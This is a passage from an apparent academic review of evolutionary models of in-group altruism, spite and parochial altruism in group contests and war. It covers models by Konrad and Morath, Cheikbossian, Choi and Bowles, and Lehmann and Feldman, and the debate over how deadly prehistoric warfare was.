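The effect also depends on relative group size. Suppose three people face six and each winner receives 60. A member of the six who spends more helps five teammates and hurts three rivals, so the others gain on average. Selection then favors spending less than self-interest would, as if the prize were worth 45. A member of the three helps two teammates and hurts six rivals, so selection favors spending as if the prize were worth 90. The effect is also weaker when each additional unit of effort costs more than the last. If the cost of effort were quadratic, members of two groups of three would overspend by about 10 percent instead of 20.

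The stability test allows only one mutant at a time, but this seems less restrictive. If two of the six people cut back from 6 to 5 and are assigned to groups at random, they average 24.29 while the other four average 24.35, so cutting back still leaves them worse off than the others. Konrad and Morath do not consider different kinds of mutants arriving together, or a lasting mix of types.

A more serious objection concerns how people learn. *Imitative Learning in Tullock Contests* (Sano 2009) argues that the imitation assumed to produce these results is implausible because it can violate individual rationality, the condition that nobody accepts a loss they could avoid by staying out. The objection applies most clearly to contests in which spending exceeds the prize. In the example, by contrast, people who spend 6 still expect to come out 24 ahead.

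Even there, the outcome depends on whom people copy. After any contest, the person with the highest payoff is the member of the winning group who spent least, so effort would fall if people imitated whoever did best. For overspending to spread, people must notice that those who spend 6 do better on average than those who spend 5. That would be hard to see when the difference is 0.16 and the outcome of each contest adds or removes 60. Genetic inheritance does not require anyone to notice, but chance could easily outweigh such a small advantage.

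### When favoritism and hostility need each other

In a different model, the two attitudes are complements. Patra, Zephania and Chakraborty (2025), in *Prejudice driven spite*, simulated populations playing the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and neither gets anything if the other rejects the offer. Each player takes both roles. As a proposer, a player offers either a low share, 10 percent of the sum in the main simulations, or a high one, 50 percent. As a responder, a player sets one of these two shares as the least they will accept. The researchers call players spiteful if they offer the low share and demand the high one. Some players are also prejudiced: they give better terms to other prejudiced players and worse terms to everyone else, as far as the limits of 10 and 50 percent allow.

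When the prejudice shifted offers and demands by less than 20 percentage points, spite was rare in large populations under strong selection. At 20 points, about half the population became spiteful. A shift of that size is just enough for two prejudiced, spiteful players to agree, because one raises the offer from 10 to 30 percent and the other lowers the demand from 50 to 30. With a smaller shift, they reject each other's offers and both get nothing.

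Patra and colleagues report that spite did not rise sharply when prejudiced players were hostile to outsiders but did not favor one another, though they do not present those simulations in detail. This fits the explanation for the threshold, because without favoritism two spiteful players would never reach a deal. The jump in spite became sharper as the population grew, whereas in Schaffer's model and in Konrad and Morath's, spite fades in large populations.

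The ultimatum game has no rival teams and no shared prize, so these simulations cannot show how much people would spend in a contest between groups. They do show that favoritism and hostility can replace or reinforce each other, depending on what each one does. In Konrad and Morath's contest, both lead to the same act, spending more on the fight. In the ultimatum game, favoritism lets hostile players cooperate with one another, but only because they recognize their own kind.

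## What changes when players can see each other's loyalties

Konrad and Morath assumed that players can't see each other's preferences. When people in a contest can see how loyal or spiteful someone is, they may change their own effort in response, and a biased person can then do better than a selfish one even in a very large population.

### How a reaction can reward spite

Alger gives the example of two people fishing in the same lake. Someone who makes effort x while the other makes effort y gets a payoff of

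(10 − y/2) · x − x².

The more one person fishes, the less the other catches for each unit of effort. Two selfish people each choose an effort of 4 and get 16.

Now suppose one of them is spiteful, with a weight of −1/2 on the other's payoff, and the other knows it. The spiteful person raises their effort to about 4.52, which makes fishing less rewarding for the selfish one, who cuts back to about 3.87. The spiteful person gets 16.02 and the selfish one 14.98. This kind of spite can spread in a large population where almost everyone is selfish and gets 16. The spiteful person has an advantage only because the selfish one cuts back. If the selfish person had stayed at 4, the spiteful one would have got only 15.73.

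Spite loses its advantage as it becomes common, since two people with this weight get only 14.81 each. The stable weight in this example is −0.2. According to Alger's review, a stable weight must equal the change in the other person's effort for each extra unit of one's own. The stable preference is therefore spite when extra effort makes the other person do less, as in the lake, and altruism when it makes the other person do more, as in work that requires two people.

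### Rivals and teammates together

Members of a group have both teammates and rivals who might react to their loyalties. Eaton, Eswaran and Oxoby (2011), in *'Us' and 'Them'*, studied a large population in which people meet at random in two groups of two. The groups first compete to seize part of a common resource, and their members then work to turn what they seized into something they can consume. In the numerical solutions, stable preferences put a positive weight on a teammate's payoff and a negative weight on the rivals' payoffs.

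In Konrad and Morath's contest, altruism and spite were substitutes. But when players have two activities, altruism can develop through one and spite through the other. Konrad and Morath saw this result as essentially a combination of two known effects of visible preferences, one favoring altruism and the other spite. The result is numerical and comes from a particular model of production, so it shows that both attitudes can be stable together, but not how generally this happens.

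### When teammates need each other's effort

Cheikbossian (2021), in *Evolutionarily stable in-group altruism in intergroup conflict over (local) public goods*, derived an exact formula for a simpler contest. Chance again places people from a large population in groups of two, but any number of groups, m, can compete. The prize is public, and a group's chance of winning is its share of all effective effort. If its members spend x₁ and x₂, the group's effective effort is

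(x₁^σ + x₂^σ)^(1/σ).

The parameter σ measures how easily one member's effort can replace the other's. At σ = 1, the efforts simply add up, as in the model so far. At lower values, the efforts are more complementary, so an uneven split wastes more effort. If two members spend 10 in total, splitting it 9 and 1 is as effective as 5 and 5 at σ = 1, but only 80 percent as effective at σ = 0.5 and 36 percent at σ = −1. As σ falls without limit, only the smaller effort counts, as when two people guard the two ends of a bridge.

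With three groups and a prize of 60 for each winner, self-interested members spend 6.67 each, whatever the value of σ, and expect a payoff of 13.33. If everyone puts a weight *a* on their teammate's payoff, they each spend (1 + *a*) times as much.

Suppose σ is 0.5 and everyone is selfish except one mutant, who visibly puts a weight of 0.1 on their teammate's payoff. The mutant spends 7.91. The teammate, who can now rely on the mutant, cuts back to 6.54. The four rivals face a stronger group and each cut back to 6.56. The table adds these changes one at a time.

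| | Chance that the mutant's group wins | Mutant's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone spends 6.67 | 33.3% | 13.33 |
| The mutant spends more | 35.3% | 13.27 |
| The teammate cuts back | 35.1% | 13.15 |
| The rivals cut back | 35.5% | 13.38 |

The mutant's extra effort and the teammate's free-riding both lower the mutant's payoff, but the rivals' reduced effort raises it by more. The teammate gets even more, 14.75. Altruism still spreads because almost all selfish people have a selfish teammate and get 13.33.

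### The stable weight

An altruist with weight a keeps spending until one more unit of effort brings back only 1/(1 + a), a loss of a/(1 + a). For that weight to be stable, other people's reactions to the extra unit must exactly cover this loss. Near the equilibrium, a unit more from the teammate is worth 1/(1 + a) to the altruist. A unit less from any one rival is worth 1/(m − 1) as much, but there are 2(m − 1) rivals. The stable weight is therefore the amount the teammate adds in response to one more unit from the altruist, plus twice the amount each rival withdraws. Cheikbossian's solution for these reactions gives

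a = ((m² − 2)(1 − σ) − m) / ((m² + 2)(1 − σ) − m(1 − 2σ)).

For three groups and a prize of 60, the results are as follows.

| σ | Teammate's response to one more unit | Each rival's response | Stable weight on teammate | Effort per member | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | −0.33 | −0.07 | −0.20 | 5.3 | 14.7 |
| 0.5 | −0.09 | −0.09 | 0.09 | 7.3 | 12.7 |
| −1 | +0.54 | −0.15 | 0.85 | 12.3 | 7.7 |

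At σ = −1, an altruist's effort makes the teammate's effort more useful, so the teammate works harder too. Members then overspend by 85 percent, compared with 20 percent in Konrad and Morath's contest between two groups of three, and a larger population does not weaken the effect. When σ is below −2, the stable weight is above 1, so members care more about their teammate's payoff than their own and spend more than would be best for their group. Nobody ends up richer, because all three groups have the same chance of winning as before.

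At σ = 0.7, the teammate can easily do the altruist's share of the work, and cuts back by a third of a unit for every extra unit the altruist spends. Someone who visibly cares little about their teammate then has an advantage, because the teammate expects them to do little and has to do more. Selection goes past indifference to a weight of −0.2, at which a person would give up some of their own payoff to make their teammate worse off. With three groups, the stable preference changes from altruism to this in-group spite when σ rises above about 0.57.

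When σ is above about 0.83, no weight is stable. The formula still gives a weight of −0.66 at σ = 0.9, but if everyone had that weight, slightly kinder and slightly more spiteful mutants would both do better than the rest. Cheikbossian describes the outcome as ever more spite within groups, though the advantage of kinder mutants suggests that a lasting mix of types might also emerge. At σ = 1, the only candidate is a weight of −1, at which nobody spends anything. That cannot last either, because a slightly less spiteful person could win the prize with a tiny effort. Visible preferences therefore do not support altruism in the contest where members' efforts add up, the same contest in which Konrad and Morath found that hidden altruism could survive.

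Having more rival groups usually favors altruism. With only two groups, rivals barely respond to a small change in a member's effort, so the stable weight depends on the teammate alone and is positive only if σ is negative. At σ = 0.5, the stable weight rises from −0.33 with two groups to 0.09 with three, 0.48 with five and 0.76 with ten, mainly because a teammate free-rides less on an altruist when there are more groups to beat. When σ is negative, the weight rises at first and then falls as more groups join.

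These results apply only to small mutations, because Cheikbossian could not show that the stable weights would resist mutants with very different preferences. When σ is negative, the contest also has other equilibria, in which both members of a group spend nothing because neither can achieve anything alone. Cheikbossian sets these aside and also leaves out any weight on the rivals' payoffs, but notes that out-group spite could equally explain the extra effort.

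### Fights that destroy the prize and races that enlarge it

The value of the prize has been fixed so far, but armies can ruin the land they are fighting over, and firms racing for a patent may make the invention more valuable. Cheikbossian's second paper of 2021, *The evolutionary stability of in-group altruism in productive and destructive group contests*, let everyone's effort change that value. The stable degree of in-group altruism is always higher when effort destroys part of the prize than when it adds to it. If effort adds enough to the prize, evolution leads to in-group spite, though this is less likely when groups are small or when many groups compete.

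A likely reason is that when rivals respond to a loyal member by cutting back their effort, they leave more of the prize intact in a destructive contest but make the prize smaller in a productive one. Their response is therefore worth less to the loyal member in a productive contest.

The prediction that war favors loyalty more than a patent race does concerns how preferences evolve over generations, so it is hard to test. Cheikbossian and Rosaz (2025), in *Productive and Destructive Group Contests*, tested how people behave in such contests. Participants spent more than the theory predicted whether the prize was fixed or depended on their efforts. Compared with a fixed prize, they spent no more when effort enlarged the prize and significantly less when effort shrank it, though this second difference was smaller with more groups. This does not contradict the prediction about loyalty, because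 even selfish people have a reason to hold back when fighting shrinks the prize.

### Can people see loyalty?

The argument for visible preferences assumes that people know one another's feelings before they choose their effort. If they don't, the altruistic mutant in the example above gets about 13.28, less than the 13.33 of a selfish person, because nobody reacts to its altruism. Alger explains that people may still adjust to how common altruists are in the population, but one rare altruist does not change that frequency. This is why self-interest is stable in large populations with random meetings.

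Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007), in *Evolution of Preferences*, compared visible and hidden preferences across a wide range of games. With hidden preferences, any stable outcome is a Nash equilibrium among self-interested players. With visible preferences, any stable outcome must be efficient, meaning that the players do as well together as they can. In a contest over a fixed prize, that would mean making no effort.

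Cheikbossian's altruists, by contrast, are stable even though their efforts leave everyone worse off. The results probably differ because the models allow different preferences. Cheikbossian considers only small changes in the weight a player puts on a teammate's payoff. If mutants could make peace with their own kind while fighting everyone else, they might displace the altruists. So whether visible preferences lead to costly loyalty depends on which other preferences could arise.

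In practice, people probably know something about one another's loyalties, but not everything. Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007) showed in *What to maximize if you must* that in almost every game, and for almost every kind of bias, some degree of bias benefits a person because of how opponents respond. Payoff-maximizing behavior may not prevail even when people observe preferences imperfectly.

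Dekel and colleagues found that their main conclusions also hold when preferences are almost always visible or almost always hidden, with one exception. Some inefficient outcomes that are stable when preferences are completely hidden can become unstable if people have even a tiny chance of seeing an opponent's preferences. Pardo (2017), in *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"*, traced this exception to the assumption that people who learn anything about an opponent's preferences learn them fully. If people instead receive a signal from which they learn almost nothing, every strict Nash equilibrium, one in which anyone who deviated alone would do worse, remains stable no matter how often the signal arrives.

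Players can also gain by faking loyalty. In the example with three groups and σ = 0.5, an altruist gets 13.38, while a selfish player who convinced everyone that they were equally altruistic but chose their effort selfishly would get 13.43. Selection would favor such impostors over real altruists until others stopped believing the signs of loyalty, so the mechanism can last only if loyalty is hard to imitate.

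People might reveal how they will act without revealing their preferences. Alger compares the work on visible preferences with biological models by John McNamara and colleagues, in which each individual inherits a rule for responding to the other's last move, and the two adjust their efforts over a series of rounds until both settle. For suitable rules, the efforts settle exactly where they would if two altruists or two spiteful people knew each other's preferences. Neighbors who skirmish every season could learn about each other this way, but armies that meet only once could not.

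Even when preferences are hidden, selection does not always favor pure self-interest, because people do not always meet at random. In *Homo Moralis* (Alger and Weibull, 2012), people cannot see one another's preferences but are more likely to meet others of their own type. Selection then favors a mixture of selfishness and a kind of morality, in which people partly choose the act that would be best if everyone else did the same. Alger, Weibull and Lehmann (2020) extended this approach to populations divided into groups with some migration between them. In these populations, people also come to care directly about the payoffs of other group members, to a degree that depends on group size, how many people migrate and the risk of conflict with other groups.

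## War and parochial altruism evolving together

The models so far assume that groups fight and explain only how much effort their members put in. Choi and Bowles asked why groups fight. In their model, two groups that meet may trade, keep apart or go to war, depending on how many of their members are hostile to outsiders and how many will risk their lives for the group. Selection acts on both traits, so the frequency of war and the willingness to fight evolve together.

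The idea that war breeds loyalty goes back to Darwin's remark about self-sacrificing tribes. *Parochial Altruism* (Rusch, Böhm and Herrmann, 2016) also credits Darwin with the hypothesis that love of one's own group and hatred of others evolved together. According to *Group Competition, Reproductive Leveling, and the Evolution of Human Altruism* (Bowles, 2006), the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane thought altruism might become established when successful tribes grew and split, because chance would give a few of the new tribes an unusually high share of altruists. Yet Haldane, Hamilton and the geneticist Sewall Wright all doubted that competition between groups was a powerful force in evolution. According to Choi and Bowles, nobody had worked out how war could have become common enough to favor altruism, or whether altruism reserved for one's own group had helped to make war common.

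### Four types of people

Each person in the model inherits two traits, which together give four types. One trait makes them altruistic or not, and the other makes them parochial or tolerant toward outsiders.

| Type | Pays for a good the group shares | Trades with tolerant outsiders | Fights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerant nonaltruist | No | Yes | No |
| Tolerant altruist | Yes | Yes | No |
| Parochial nonaltruist | No | No | No |
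| Parochial altruist | Yes | No | Yes |

Altruism and parochialism both put a person at a disadvantage within a group. An altruist gives up 0.01 to produce a benefit of 0.02, which all 26 members share equally, so less than 0.001 of it comes back to the altruist. Parochial people miss out on trade. When two groups meet peacefully, each tolerant person gains 0.001 from every tolerant member of the other group, or up to 0.026, which can be more than twice what an altruist gives up.

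Parochial altruists bear the costs of both parochialism and altruism, and 14 percent of them die in any war their group fights. Survivors share in the gains from victory, and each fighter makes victory a little more likely. But Choi and Bowles found that the risk of death far outweighs this personal benefit, so a parochial altruist could expect substantially more descendants by becoming tolerant, nonaltruistic or both. All the fighting in the model is therefore in excess of the self-interested benchmark.

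Neither trait could spread alone, because altruists would have no wars to win without parochialism, and hostile groups would have nobody willing to fight without altruism. Choi and Bowles also ruled out an easier way for altruism to spread, in which generous groups prosper and outgrow their neighbors. They fixed the number of places in each group, so a group can expand only by conquest.

### One generation and one encounter

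The simulation has 20 groups of 26 adults, and everyone starts out as a tolerant nonaltruist. Choi and Bowles chose these numbers to resemble foragers of the late Pleistocene and early Holocene, before about 7,000 years ago. Counting children and the old, each group would have about 78 people, perhaps an alliance of three bands.

Every generation begins with each group meeting another. If there is a war, children of the winners fill the places of the dead. Members of each group then play the game in which altruists give up some of their own payoff for the shared good, and those with higher payoffs are more likely to become parents. A child inherits each trait from a randomly chosen parent, so the child of a parochial altruist and a tolerant nonaltruist is equally likely to be any of the four types. Mutation occasionally changes a trait. Finally the parents die, and 25 percent of the new generation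 moves to other groups.

In Choi and Bowles (2007), *Algorithm Structure for the Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, the probability that a meeting between two groups is peaceful equals the product of the shares of tolerant members in each group. Otherwise, the meeting is hostile. If 60 percent of group A and 80 percent of group B are tolerant, the meeting is peaceful with probability 0.48 and hostile with probability 0.52.

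Suppose also that parochial altruists make up 30 percent of A and 10 percent of B. A hostile meeting turns into war with probability equal to the gap between these shares, 0.2. The side with more fighters wins with probability one half plus half the gap, or 0.6. Otherwise the war ends in a draw.

| Outcome | Chance | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Peaceful meeting | 48% | Tolerant members of A gain about 0.021 each, those of B about 0.016 |
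| Hostile meeting without war | 42% | Nobody trades and nobody dies |
| War ending in a draw | 4% | 14% of the fighters on both sides die |
| Victory for A | 6% | 14% of the fighters die, and then half of B's remaining members |

The last figure comes from a rule that a defeat kills a share of the losing group's remaining members, whether they fought or not, equal to 2.5 times the gap. Here that share is 50 percent, so A's children then take over about 13 of B's 26 places.

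Such a victory makes parochialism rarer in the winning group, A, but more common across the two groups. Before the war, 40 percent of A and 20 percent of B are parochial, an average of 30 percent. A's share falls to about 37 percent because some of its fighters die. B's share rises to about 28 percent because many of its people are now children of A. The average for the two groups rises to about 33 percent.

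Choi and Bowles assumed that evenly matched groups rarely fight, since people, like other primates, tend to avoid costly fights against equals. In their model, the difference in strength between two groups affects whether war breaks out, whether the stronger side wins, and how many of the losers die. Large differences therefore matter disproportionately more than small ones.

| Gap in the share of parochial altruists | Chance that a hostile meeting becomes war | Chance that the stronger side wins | Remaining losers killed | Weaker group's average loss per hostile meeting |
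|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 0% | – | – | 0% |
| 10 points | 10% | 55% | 25% | 1.4% |
| 20 points | 20% | 60% | 50% | 6% |
| 40 points | 40% | 70% | 100% | 28% |

The last column excludes deaths among fighters. Doubling the gap from 20 to 40 points makes the average loss almost five times as large.

### Two lasting states

Choi and Bowles ran the simulation for 50,000 generations at a time. The population spent most of its time close to one of two states.

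| | Peaceful state | Warlike state |
|---|---|---|
| Altruists | about 15% | about 85% |
| Parochial people | about 15% | about 85% |
| Parochial altruists | 4% | about two-thirds |
| Hostile meetings | 24% | about three-quarters |

In the warlike state, 3.6 percent of the population dies in war each generation. The reported share of hostile meetings is lower than the model's rule implies. If two-thirds of every group were parochial altruists, at most a third could be tolerant, and at least 89 percent of meetings would be hostile.

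The tolerant and parochial states both tend to persist. When most groups are tolerant, most meetings are peaceful and tolerant people gain from trade. Wars are too rare to make up for what altruists and parochial people lose within their groups. When most people are parochial, there is little trade to miss, so parochial people lose almost nothing by their hostility to outsiders. Altruists still do worse than the nonaltruists in their own group, but wars mostly pit groups with many parochial altruists against groups with fewer. The extra descendants a group gains from a fighter's sacrifice therefore come mostly from other parochial altruists, even though nobody in the model chooses mates or companions of their own type.

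The population occasionally switches between the peaceful and warlike states because groups meet, individuals pair up and migrate, and traits mutate at random. By chance, one group can become full of parochial altruists while its neighbors have few, and the resulting conquests can move the whole population into the warlike state. Chance can also return the population to peace. A switch to war can take fewer than 200 generations, or about 5,000 years. Choi and Bowles suggested that this might help explain why some groups of early humans expanded so fast, including those who spread from Africa to Australia in about 10,000 years.

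War is most frequent when parochial altruists make up 40 to 70 percent of the population. Above that level it becomes rarer, because most groups then have about the same number of fighters. War can therefore be rare in a population where most people are ready to fight.

Larger groups and more migration reduce both the share of parochial altruists and the number of war deaths. Chance produces smaller differences between large groups, and migration evens out differences, so there are fewer wars and each has less effect. Parochial altruists do better when wars kill more of the losing side's civilians, and also when the winning fighters have children with the losing group's survivors. As wars kill more of the fighters, the share of deaths due to war rises and then falls, because few parochial altruists are left to start wars.

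Unlike altruism and spite in Konrad and Morath's contest, altruism and hostility are complements here, because hostility leads to the wars that altruism helps win. A parochial person in this model gives up trade but need not want outsiders to suffer, so parochialism is not the same as spite. Choi and Bowles thought their model could explain spite as well, and pointed to an experiment in Papua New Guinea in which people paid to punish others who had been ungenerous. Punishers treated people from another language group more severely when the victim was from their own. Each unit spent on punishment cost the target three, so punishing an outsider improved the relative position of the punisher's group.

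*The demography of human warfare can drive sex differences in altruism* lists a later model by García and van den Bergh as a further account of how the two traits could evolve together. That model appeared in 2011 in *Evolution of parochial altruism by multilevel selection*. "Multilevel" means that selection acts among the members of a group and among groups at the same time.

### How much sacrifice war could support

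Whether war and parochial altruism evolved together depends on how often early humans killed one another in conflicts between groups, and on how much the groups differed. In a 2006 article, Bowles compared genetic data from recent foragers using F, the share of all genetic variation that lies between groups rather than within them. Wright had guessed that F was about 0.02 in humans, too low for competition between groups to matter much. Bowles found a median of 0.076 in 13 sets of data. He also argued that sharing food and limiting men to one wife made altruism less of a disadvantage by narrowing the differences in reproductive success within a group.

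Bowles (2009), in *Did Warfare Among Ancestral Hunter-Gatherers Affect the Evolution of Human Social Behaviors?*, asked how costly an altruistic trait could be and still spread. He treated many small losses as equivalent to an occasional decisive war in which the losers all die and the winners take their land. If a share δ of all deaths is due to war, then a share δ of groups must lose such a war each generation, and twice as many must take part in one. The greatest cost that selection would tolerate, as a fraction of a person's expected number of descendants, is then

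c* = 4δλ · [F/(1 − F) + 1/n],

where n is the size of the group and λ is how steeply its chance of winning rises with its share of altruists. Bowles applied the formula to three foraging peoples of Arnhem Land in northern Australia, with F = 0.04, n = 26 and λ = 2. With that value of λ, a group with 10 percentage points more altruists than its opponent wins 60 percent of the time.

| | Deaths due to war | Greatest cost (c*) | Part that returns to the altruist | Net sacrifice |
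|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murngin | 21% | 13.3% | 6.4% | 6.9% |
| Tiwi | 10% | 6.4% | 3.1% | 3.3% |
| Anbara | 4.5% | 2.9% | 1.4% | 1.5% |

The term 1/n reflects the altruist's own share of the group's better chance of survival. A self-interested person would give up that much anyway, so only the last column measures the sacrifice beyond self-interest. Even 3 percent is a large sacrifice in evolutionary terms. Without competition between groups, a trait that required it would fall from 90 percent of a group to 10 percent in about 150 generations.

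These results depend heavily on λ, which Bowles said nobody can estimate for hunter-gatherers. In 2006 he had used values of 1/2 and 1. With λ at 1/2, every cost in the table falls to a quarter of its size, and the net sacrifice among the Anbara falls to about 0.4 percent.

The death rate may matter less than the debate about it suggests. Bowles gave the example of an altruistic warrior who dies in one victory out of five, while nonaltruists survive all victories and everyone dies in a defeat. The warrior's extra risk is 0.2δ. Since c* is also proportional to δ, the death rate cancels out when the two are compared. With the Arnhem Land figures, the warrior's trait spreads if λ is above about 0.62, however common war is. Less war would slow the process but not reverse it. The death rate determines the outcome only for altruism that also lowers the altruist's fitness in peacetime, such as sharing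 food or contributing to a common good, as altruists do in Choi and Bowles's model.

### How deadly prehistoric war was

Bowles's first survey put war at 13 percent of deaths in the archaeological data and 15 percent in the ethnographic data, compared with under 1 percent of male deaths in Europe and the United States in the twentieth century. For the 2009 article he reviewed 34 sources and excluded those he found unrepresentative, unreliable or inadequate. War accounted for an average of 14 percent of deaths both in 15 archaeological sources and in 8 studies of recent foragers. This is almost four times the 3.6 percent in Choi and Bowles's warlike state.

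The share of deaths due to war varied widely around the averages. At a burial site in Nubia more than 12,000 years old, war seemed to have caused 46 percent of deaths, but the figure was 3 percent at another site nearby and zero at Gobero in Niger. Among recent foragers, estimates ranged from 4 percent for the Anbara to 30 percent for the Ache of Paraguay.

Bowles described biases that could make skeletal estimates of deaths in war too high or too low. Many foragers did not bury their dead, and archaeologists may be more eager to publish a skeleton with an arrowhead in it than one without. A wound also does not show whether the killer came from another group. On the other hand, many violent deaths leave no trace on bone. When US Army surgeons treated arrow wounds during the Indian Wars, fewer than a third of the arrows had struck bone. Most skeletons are also incomplete. One museum collection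 from California holds the remains of 2,185 people but only 12,044 bones, not counting those of the hands and feet.

He also argued indirectly from population growth. The human population grew very slowly or not at all from about 120,000 to 20,000 years ago, although foragers living in peace can increase by more than 2 percent a year. Frequent killing between groups could explain this, but so could famine or the period's sharp swings in climate.

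In *Lethal Aggression in Mobile Forager Bands*, Fry and Söderberg (2013) reached a very different conclusion. They thought that small nomadic bands had little reason or ability to wage war. Such bands have no leaders who can order people to fight, own little worth stealing, have relatives in neighboring bands, and can move away from trouble. To test this, they examined all 148 killings recorded in the main early ethnographies of 21 nomadic foraging societies, which they took from a standard cross-cultural sample.

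Fry and Söderberg examined 148 killings in 21 societies. In 55 percent of the cases with clear information, one person had killed one other. Many killings grew out of jealousy, insults or revenge on a particular killer, and only two were over borders or resources. Disputes between groups accounted for 34 percent, but most of those cases came from the Tiwi, who accounted for 69 of the 148 killings. Without the Tiwi, the figure was 15 percent. In 10 of the societies, no killing involved more than one attacker. Fry and Söderberg concluded that most of the deaths were homicides, a few were feuds and only a minority were war. They also objected that Bowles had counted massacres of indigenous people by settlers and ranchers as deaths in war.

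Bowles (2013), in *Comment on Fry and Soderberg*, answered that his model needs the share of all deaths due to conflict between groups, whereas Fry and Söderberg had calculated the share of killings. The two measures can differ greatly. For example, the Tiwi were by far the most violent people in Fry and Söderberg's sample but below average in Bowles's, with 10 percent of deaths due to war. Motives are also irrelevant to selection. If several members of one group kill a member of another out of jealousy, the effect on the next generation is the same as if they had fought over land. Bowles conceded that two of his 23 estimates included killings by people who were not hunter-gatherers, but dropping both lowered the average only from 14 to 13 percent.

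He also argued that recent nomads are probably more peaceful than their ancestors, because they lived under governments that tried to suppress fighting and in a stable climate that gave neighbors time to establish peaceful relations. Fry and Söderberg had also left out settled foragers, some of whom fought a great deal.

Glowacki (2024), in *The controversial origins of war and peace*, reexamined the ethnographies and found a more basic problem. Fry and Söderberg's method recorded no deaths when a text described warfare without giving specific ones. They counted one killing among the Yukaghir of Siberia, a case of cannibalism during starvation, but the same source describes raids, captive women and an attack on a camp in which the warriors were killed in their sleep. Glowacki found similar gaps for the Kaska, the Micmac and the Andaman Islanders. He also reports that a 2019 reanalysis by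 Raymond Hames, which dropped unclear cases, put killings between groups at 50.8 percent. Glowacki is not neutral, since Fry and Söderberg were arguing partly against his earlier work with the primatologist Richard Wrangham, but readers can check the passages he quotes.

Newer archaeology has cast doubt on whether nomads are the right model for early humans. At Kalambo Falls in Zambia, archaeologists have found logs that were cut to fit together about 476,000 years ago and may have been part of a dwelling or a fishing platform. Glowacki takes this as a sign that some early humans stayed in resource-rich places for long periods, as more recent semi-settled foragers did. The logs are not evidence of fighting, but war was common among those more recent foragers, though its frequency varied greatly.

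Fry and Söderberg's figures cannot settle the question because they count killings without the population sizes and time periods needed to calculate death rates. Bowles's 23 estimates come from scattered places and times, so they do not establish what was typical, but they make it likely that some foragers lost at least as many people to war as Choi and Bowles's model requires. Glowacki concludes that small-scale war is older than farming and settled life, but that cooperation between groups is also part of human evolutionary history.

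### Genes or culture

Even if war was deadly enough, it could have driven the evolution of parochial altruism only if differences in the trait were inherited. Choi and Bowles modeled genetic inheritance but stressed that there is no evidence that genes for parochialism or this kind of altruism exist, or that genes could control anything as complex as helping one's group and killing outsiders. They claimed only that a warlike predisposition, if humans have one, could have evolved in this way. Any conclusions about behavior today would also have to account for learning from peers and other adults, since teaching can redirect or override hostility to outsiders.

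Böhm, Glowacki and colleagues (2025), in *Untangling altruism and parochialism in human intergroup conflict*, distinguish a biological reading of the model, in which a population's genes change over long periods, from a cultural reading, in which people's preferences change within a lifetime or over a few generations. They judge that most scholars now find the biological reading implausible, because critics have rejected the assumptions that Choi and Bowles used to fit the model to early humans.

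That judgement rests on five cited works, not a survey of the field, and members of their own team wrote or co-wrote three of the five. One of the other two is a 2021 article by M. Dyble, whose title states that the result depends heavily on population structure and on how many civilians and fighters die. Choi and Bowles had already reported that group size, migration and death rates affected their results, so the dispute is about how far the model's settings can differ from theirs before parochial altruism disappears. Nobody knows the Pleistocene values with much precision.

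The cultural reading avoids some of these difficulties. Bowles pointed out that neighboring groups differ much more in their customs than in their genes, so the same amount of war would produce stronger selection on customs. He modeled genes because they were the harder case, not because he thought they were more important. Culture can also change much faster than genes. A switch that takes 5,000 years cannot explain why people now fight neighbors they traded with a generation ago.

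But the cultural interpretation needs its own evidence, and experiments by Böhm and colleagues gave it mixed support. One difficulty is that individuals in Choi and Bowles's model are either parochial toward all outsiders or tolerant of them all, whereas real people may be hostile to one group and friendly to another.

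## Kinship, conquest and personal gain as reasons to fight for a group

In Choi and Bowles's model, people who fight for their group can expect fewer descendants than people who don't, so fighting is altruistic in the biological sense. Real fighting may not be altruistic, because a man who dies conquering a neighbor's land can still spread his genes if his relatives settle there, and a man who survives may come home with captives or higher standing. How much of the willingness to fight is altruistic depends on the size of these gains.

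### Relatives on the winning side

*War and the evolution of belligerence and bravery* (Lehmann and Feldman, 2008) splits the willingness to fight into two traits. Belligerence raises the chance that a man's group attacks another, but it takes time and energy. Bravery raises the chance that his group wins, whether attacking or defending, but it brings a risk of injury or death in every battle.

Their population consists of very many groups, each with room for N men and N women. In every generation, some of the young move to another group, groups go to war, and the young then compete for adult places. After a victory, the winners' young also compete for places in the defeated group.

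The winners can gain mates, territory or both. Their men can replace the defeated men and father children with the women of the conquered group, and their women can replace the defeated women and raise children on the conquered land. Lehmann and Feldman found that either gain alone can favor belligerence and bravery in men. When the winners gain only territory, a fighter gets no extra mates, but the women who settle the land are likely to share his genes.

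Lehmann and Feldman published a correction in 2009 to the way they had measured relatedness. Lehmann (2011), in *The Demographic Benefits of Belligerence and Bravery*, then derived the condition in a simpler form, for groups of N people of a single sex. Bravery spreads if

c < 2f · g · (1 − h) · K.

Here c is the fraction of expected descendants that a brave person gives up. In each generation, the group has a chance f of attacking another group and the same chance of being attacked. g is how much the group's chance of winning would rise if all its members were brave, and h is the share of places that the losers keep after a defeat. The 2 is there because bravery helps in both attack and defense. For belligerence, the formula has no 2, and f · g is replaced by the extra chance of attacking times the chance of then winning.

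The last term, K, measures relatedness within the group and includes the fighter's own share of the gain. If a fraction m of the young migrate after the war and the victors replace the losers completely, then

K = (1 − m) / (N · [1 − (1 − m)²]).

Suppose a group attacks another in half of all generations and is attacked just as often, and its chance of winning would be 20 percentage points higher if all its members were brave. The condition then gives the following limits on how much an individual can lose by being brave.

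| People per group | Share who migrate | Greatest cost if members were unrelated | Greatest cost with relatedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 10% | 0.7% | 3.8% |
| 25 | 25% | 0.6% | 1.4% |
| 50 | 10% | 0.4% | 1.9% |
| 50 | 25% | 0.3% | 0.7% |

Selection would favor the costs in the third column even if group members were unrelated, because a brave person's own children share in the victory. Any tolerable cost beyond that is a sacrifice for relatives. With little migration, relatedness makes the tolerable cost about five times as large, even in a group of 50. If only men fight but both sexes gain, as in the 2008 model, the tolerable cost for a man doubles.

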